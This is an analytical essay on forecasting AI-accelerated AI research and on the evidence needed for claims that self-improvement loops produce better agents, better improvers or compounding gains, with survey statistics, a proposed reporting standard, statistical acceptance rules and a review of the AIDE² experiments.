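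A third view is that forecasters should rely mainly on company data. These data cover frontier models, real research and the people who work with the agents, so forecasters don't have to guess how a five-minute training run relates to one that takes months. This view is hard to fault when the question is whether AI is speeding up research now, because even a rough direct measurement can be more informative than many indirect ones. But the data come from a few companies, outsiders can't repeat the measurements, and many changes happened at once. Small experiments are better for finding causes, so which kind of evidence to use depends on the forecast.

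### How forecasters reasoned in November 2026

Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra mostly argues about the present, reasoning that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers several times as productive. For the future, Cotra assumes that more capable AI will keep making researchers more productive, and calls this a reasonable default. If the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra has much more direct evidence for the current pace than for compounding.

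Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Besides METR's assessment, Patel cites figures on agent use inside companies. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures only spending. Anthropic's is closer to a measure of automation, but it doesn't show how much the work Claude led contributed.

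Mathematics was also a major reason for Patel's change of mind. Patel accepts that AI has done best on well-defined problems and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions. But Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which methods work and don't need a theory of why. This argument about timing is plausible, but for the feedback forecast it leaves open how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find.

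The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made one of the largest updates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its members forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

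METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's version of their model. A result this unlikely under the model is also evidence against it. If they had been 80% confident in the model, and the same acceleration had a 40% chance under other reasonable models, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1 and their confidence should fall to 29%.

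Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods reuse much of the same data, including METR's estimate and productivity reports from staff, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Lifland and colleagues also looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

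Mowshowitz made only minor updates after reading the same assessment, having already made major ones. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, and people at the companies had long been saying that progress was fast. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz goes too far in thinking that anyone who made a major update in November must have made a mistake before, because an outside team's estimate can reasonably count for more than statements by a company preparing to sell shares. But a forecaster who already believed those statements should not count the same acceleration twice.

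Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave feedback the least weight. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%. For that to happen, AI would have to keep making much better use of fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data through many rounds of improvement. Erdil considers the existing evidence insufficient for a higher probability. The doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't show what would happen if the company's computing power stopped growing. Erdil still expects rapid progress, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, but gives 2040 as a median date for full automation.

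Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and considers full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027. Patel reports that the two did not consider the difference between their probabilities huge. Moving from 20% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 4. Ten ordinary benchmark gains would not reach that ratio once we allow for their dependence on one another. A replicated same-start success would be enough if Erdil accepted the illustrative ratio of 6, but he could reasonably reply that a small task has a chance of success well above 10% even if feedback at frontier scale soon fades.

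## What evidence should be required for each kind of claim?

A replicated success on a same-start test would change most forecasts more than another benchmark gain would, but few teams have run the test even once. Chen and colleagues examined 90 papers, 26 of which claim a better improver. Only four of those 26 include a same-start test with equal budgets.

Other checks are more common, but testing on unused tasks is the only one that appears in more than half of the full set of 90 papers. The second column of figures comes from a random sample that people checked.

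| Practice | All 90 papers | Human-checked sample of 29 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on tasks that nobody used for selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audits at several points during the run | 43% | 45% |
| A rival method with a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| Audits of two or more complete loop runs | 22% | 14% |
| A null control | 19% | 28% |
| An acceptance rule that allows for noise | 19% | 14% |

Only six of the 90 papers combine audits during the run, audited reruns and a matched budget. Although 87% include a comparison, fewer than half of those papers match the budgets.

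The two columns differ partly because an AI assistant did the first round of coding. A person then coded 30 randomly chosen papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing who had given which answer. The third reader sided with the person in 174 of them. Overall, the assistant was right on 81% of the items.

Chen and colleagues clarified their rules after this check and had the assistant recode the affected items, but nobody checked most of the individual answers for the other papers. The 60% figure is therefore probably too high. One sampled paper was ineligible, and seven of the remaining 29 mention recursive self-improvement only as a motivation. In the other 22, which are the fairest comparison with the 90, the rates were 45% for unused tasks and 14% for audited reruns. Because the sample is small, the true rate for audited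 reruns could plausibly be between 5% and 33%. The count of four in 26 is more reliable because an independent human coder examined all of those comparisons.

### A standard for each claim

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard that draws on the survey by Wu and colleagues. The survey's protocol includes sealed test tasks, scheduled audits, repeated runs, and tests of earlier and later improvers from the same starting states. The table below extends both the standard and the protocol. W marks items from the survey, C those from Chen and colleagues, P those from two papers on robots and other physical systems, and N new proposals. All the wording in the last column is new.

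| Claim | Required design | Comparator | Number of loop runs | What to publish | Wording that weaker evidence permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | Audit on tasks unused for selection (W, C), with an independent grader (C) | The starting agent at equal running cost (C). If the loop gets the credit, also a simpler method with the loop's budget (W, C) | One, if the claim is about one agent (N) | How the team chose the final version (C) | "The development score rose" |
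| Accumulation | Audits at rounds fixed in advance (W, C) | The starting agent without updates (W) | One, if the claim is about one run (N) | Development and audit scores for the same rounds (C) | "The final agent is better than the first" |
| Repeatability | Complete runs from the same start, each with an audit (W, C) | The starting agent (N) | At least two (C), and five to claim that the loop usually works (N) | The spread across runs (C), including failed runs (N) | "One run produced a better agent" |
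| Better improver | Same-start test with audits of the resulting agents (W, C) | The earlier improver with an equal budget (W, C) | Enough for 80% power to detect the smallest difference that matters (N) | The difference and its uncertainty (C), and each improver's own gain (P) | "The loop can rewrite its improver" |
| Compounding | Same-start tests over a stated number of rounds (C), with at least three successive improvers (N) | Each improver's predecessor (C), and a revision made without new experience (P) | Three times as many per improver as for one equally precise comparison (N) | Total cost (C), including the cost of finding each improver (N) | "Gains accumulated over five rounds" |
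| Faster frontier development | Production-scale tests of the agents' discoveries, and a trial that randomly assigns projects to newer or older models (N) | Similar projects with the older models (N) | Count projects, not loop runs: about 25 per group to detect a 1.5-fold speed-up (N) | Computing power, staffing and the share of work affected, with full evidence for an outside evaluator (N) | "The agent speeds up this task" |

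Every paper should also report the number of candidates and seeds, the cost, and any human repairs to the system. In the robot-learning loop whose target task never succeeded, people repaired the harness about twice for every change the loop accepted. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, also ask that papers report regressions, meaning tasks on which the updated agent does worse. An agent with a net gain of seven working programs may have fixed ten and broken three.

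Five runs are a reasonable minimum for claiming that a loop usually works. If all five succeed, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is above about 55%. With two successes out of two, that bound drops to about 22%. To estimate the average gain, a team should instead use the variation between a few pilot runs to calculate how many more it needs.

A later improver can beat an earlier one and still make an agent worse. If the earlier improver makes the agent four points worse and the later one makes it one point worse, the later one is better by three points even though both do harm. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore requires the later improver's gain to be positive as well as larger than the earlier one's.

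*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether improvement can continue. An improver that has already been updated once produces two separate revisions of itself, one using what it has learned since that update and one using only its earlier knowledge. The first revision must outperform both the second and the improver that produced them. If it outperforms only that improver, the gain may have come from another round of editing rather than from the new experience.

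The trial for frontier development needs many projects because their lengths vary widely. The figure of 25 per group assumes that the logarithm of project time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical project takes between 0.6 and 1.6 times the median. Many researchers would refuse to give up a new model, but a company could introduce it to different teams in randomly chosen weeks, so that each team works without it only briefly. Such a trial would measure the effect on short projects better than on work that takes a year.

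### Null controls

The simplest null control is to run a null loop, in which every proposal is an exact copy of the starting agent. This measures the false gain directly, whereas the null-loop formula can only estimate it from assumptions about the noise.

Grading a copy costs as much as grading a real proposal, so a full control can nearly double the cost of an experiment. A cheaper option is to grade the starting agent 20 times, which gives the standard deviation of its grades to within about 16%, and then use the formula to estimate the effect of selection. For AIDE², that estimate would replace the rough guess that selection contributed up to a sixth or a third of the rise in the private grade.

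Another kind of null control keeps the real proposals but accepts them at random. If this produces an agent that does as well in an audit as the normal loop's agent, the scores did not help guide the search.

### Acceptance rules with error guarantees

A loop can also use a statistical test to decide which changes to keep. Ordinary tests are not valid if the improver has seen earlier results on the same tasks, because its proposals may be tailored to those tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule called REUSE. The improver can use separate development tasks without limit, but it receives no information from the evaluation tasks except which proposals the rule accepted.

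Only a limited number of acceptance histories are possible, so the rule can divide a permitted chance of error among all of them. Let α be the chance of making any false acceptance in the whole run, *K* the number of proposals per round, and *p* the number of earlier acceptances. In round *t*, each proposal gets an error allowance of

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

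where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had the acceptances. The rule looks at tasks that only one of the two versions solves. It accepts the new version if a fair coin would be sufficiently unlikely to give it so many wins. Part of δ goes to this test and the rest to estimating a minimum size for the gain.

The guarantee requires large test sets. Suppose the toy firm sets α at 5%, makes one proposal per round and allocates half of δ to the test. If the two versions differ on 20 programs in the first round, the new one has to repair at least 16 of them. By round 20, after two acceptances, a new version that repairs everything the current one does would have to repair 26 more programs. The toy firm's whole loop gained only 12 repairs, so this rule would have accepted few or no proposals.

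Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a larger problem, in which a small language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that classifies types of land cover. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. They called an acceptance false if the change brought no improvement on 50,000 other examples. With 2,000 evaluation examples, 20.7% of the worst rival rule's acceptances were false. None of REUSE's acceptances were false, out of about 270 across both sizes.

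However, avoiding false acceptances barely changed the final result. With 2,000 examples, a loop that kept the best-scoring proposal made 75 false acceptances over its 30 runs, but its accuracy rose by an average of 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. Auditing the final program would have been enough to show that either loop had worked. The guarantee is more useful when researchers treat the number of accepted changes as evidence, or when they have no fresh tasks left for an audit. The guarantee would not have covered AIDE²'s main run, because the outer agent could read the private grades of earlier versions.

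### Preregistration and independent reruns

Preregistration means publishing the plan for an experiment before running it. For a same-start test, the plan should name the two improvers, the starting agents, the main benchmark, the number of runs and the rule for stopping. It doesn't have to include predictions of what the improvers will discover. According to Chen and colleagues, the MedForge-RSI experiments on fake medical images used preregistered configurations, which made it harder to leave out results that failed to repeat.

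A public register would also show how many planned tests never led to a paper, which readers need to know to judge the published successes.

Reruns by the original team measure how much results vary by chance. A rerun by another team can also reveal whether the result depended on unreported repairs or choices. The outside team should rerun the whole loop, not just retest the final agent, so the original team has to release the starting agent, prompts, task code and exact model version as well as the final agent.

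### How AIDE² measures up

AIDE² meets most of the standard for a better product, but only parts of it for the process claims.

| Claim | What Srikanth and colleagues did | What is missing | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | Tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks with equal limits | A simple sampling method with the same budget | "The main run produced a better research agent" |
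| Accumulation | Audited the starting agent and the versions from steps 47 and 85 | Audits of the other five accepted versions, on a schedule fixed in advance | "Most of the audited gain had arrived by step 47, with a clear later gain on one benchmark" |
| Repeatability | Completed three runs, all with accepted rewrites | Audits of the final agents from the other two runs | "All three runs raised the development score" |
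| Better improver | Ran a discovered agent and the human-engineered one from the same start, three times each | An earlier discovered version or the starting agent as comparator, audits, and more runs | "The comparison with the human-engineered improver was inconclusive" |
| Compounding | No test | Same-start tests of at least three successive improvers | None |
| Faster frontier development | No test | Production-scale tests and a trial on company projects | "The agent did better on several small research tasks" |

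The product result is stronger than one from a single benchmark because the outside tests varied both the model and the kind of limit. The loop had developed the research agent with Gemini 3 Flash, but Srikanth and colleagues ran the weather task with Gemini 3.1 Pro and FML-Bench with GPT-5.4. FML-Bench also limited each agent to 100 steps instead of limiting its spending, so shorter prompts could not give it extra steps, although they did prevent the early stops that affected five of the starting agent's 54 runs.

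Weco could test the final agents from the other two runs on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 for at most $1,750. If both beat the starting agent, Weco would have three audited successes in three runs, which would be good evidence of repeatability but not enough to say that the loop usually works. Auditing the five untested versions from the main run would cost at most another $4,375.

Testing the claim of a better improver would cost much more. Auditing the six final agents from the existing comparison would cost up to $5,250 and remove the inflation caused by selection, but three runs per improver would still be too few. Chen and colleagues rightly treat the comparison as a test with an uncertain result rather than a missing test. Weco deserves credit for publishing it, and the standard of evidence should not make an unreported comparison look better than an inconclusive one.

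### When reruns cost too much

A team that can afford only one run should narrow its claim rather than expect readers to accept a broader one on less evidence. It can still show that the run produced a better agent, but it should avoid statements about what the loop usually does. Chen and colleagues recommend this approach when reruns are not feasible.

Researchers can often learn more for the same money by doing several short runs instead of one long one. Most of AIDE²'s gains on outside benchmarks came by step 47, so two runs of 50 steps might have been more informative than one of 100. Short runs would miss improvements that appear only late, so they are a poor way to test for accumulation or compounding. Using cheaper tasks can also help, such as Polyglot instead of SWE-bench for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

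Not every paper needs an independent replication. Funders could pay for reruns of the few results that forecasters or governments rely on most. That would be better than asking every small laboratory to repeat an eight-day experiment 17 times.

### When models change before the replication ends

A company may withdraw a model before another team can repeat an experiment, and test environments also change. Ye and colleagues had to drop some tasks from SCUBA, a benchmark of customer-management software, because website updates had made them invalid. Zhou and colleagues note that recording software versions makes many coding results repeatable, but that changing environments still limit repeatability. Open-weight models and saved copies of the test environment reduce the problem. A team with enough computers can also avoid some of the delay by doing its runs in parallel.

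A same-start test can use a newer model than the original paper did, as long as both improvers use the same one. If the later improver still does better, its advantage is more general than the first experiment showed. If the advantage disappears, the original result may have been luck, or the newer model may do just as well without the help. To tell which, the team would also have to repeat the test with the old model.

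For a forecast about current systems, the newer model is usually the more relevant one.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

The most serious objection to a high standard of evidence is that it could delay a needed warning. If progress is about to accelerate, 17 more runs could be a bad use of the remaining time.

This would be a strong objection if people had to believe a claim before they could act on it, but they don't. A precaution is worth taking if

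probability that it is needed > cost of the precaution / harm it would prevent

Suppose self-sustaining acceleration would cause $50 million of preventable harm at one company. A precaution that costs $1 million and prevents all of this harm is worth taking if the probability of acceleration is above 2%. An equally effective precaution that costs $20 million is worth taking only if the probability is above 40%. A forecaster who gives acceleration a 20% chance should support the first precaution without waiting for more evidence, even though they think acceleration probably won't happen.

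With the illustrative numbers for updating forecasts, an ordinary benchmark gain would raise this forecast to 22%, which would change neither decision. A replicated same-start success would raise it to 60%, which would justify the expensive precaution as well. The evidence in the table therefore matters most for expensive measures, such as pausing a training run. Cheap ones, such as keeping full logs of an improvement loop, limiting its internet access or telling an outside evaluator about it, can start earlier. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress already works partly this way, since an expected doubling of the pace can be enough to cross it.

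Real harms are much harder to quantify, and some would be impossible to reverse. That is a reason to act at lower probabilities, but not to describe weak evidence as strong. A researcher can warn that there may be a one-in-five chance of acceleration and that this is high enough to justify a particular precaution. Admitting that no experiment has yet shown compounding doesn't weaken the warning, and it makes the researcher less likely to lose credibility if acceleration does not come.

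Reassuring claims have to meet the same standard. If a company wants to drop a precaution because its agents did no better as improvers than their predecessors, it should show that the test could have detected an advantage large enough to matter, which would rarely be possible with only three runs per improver.
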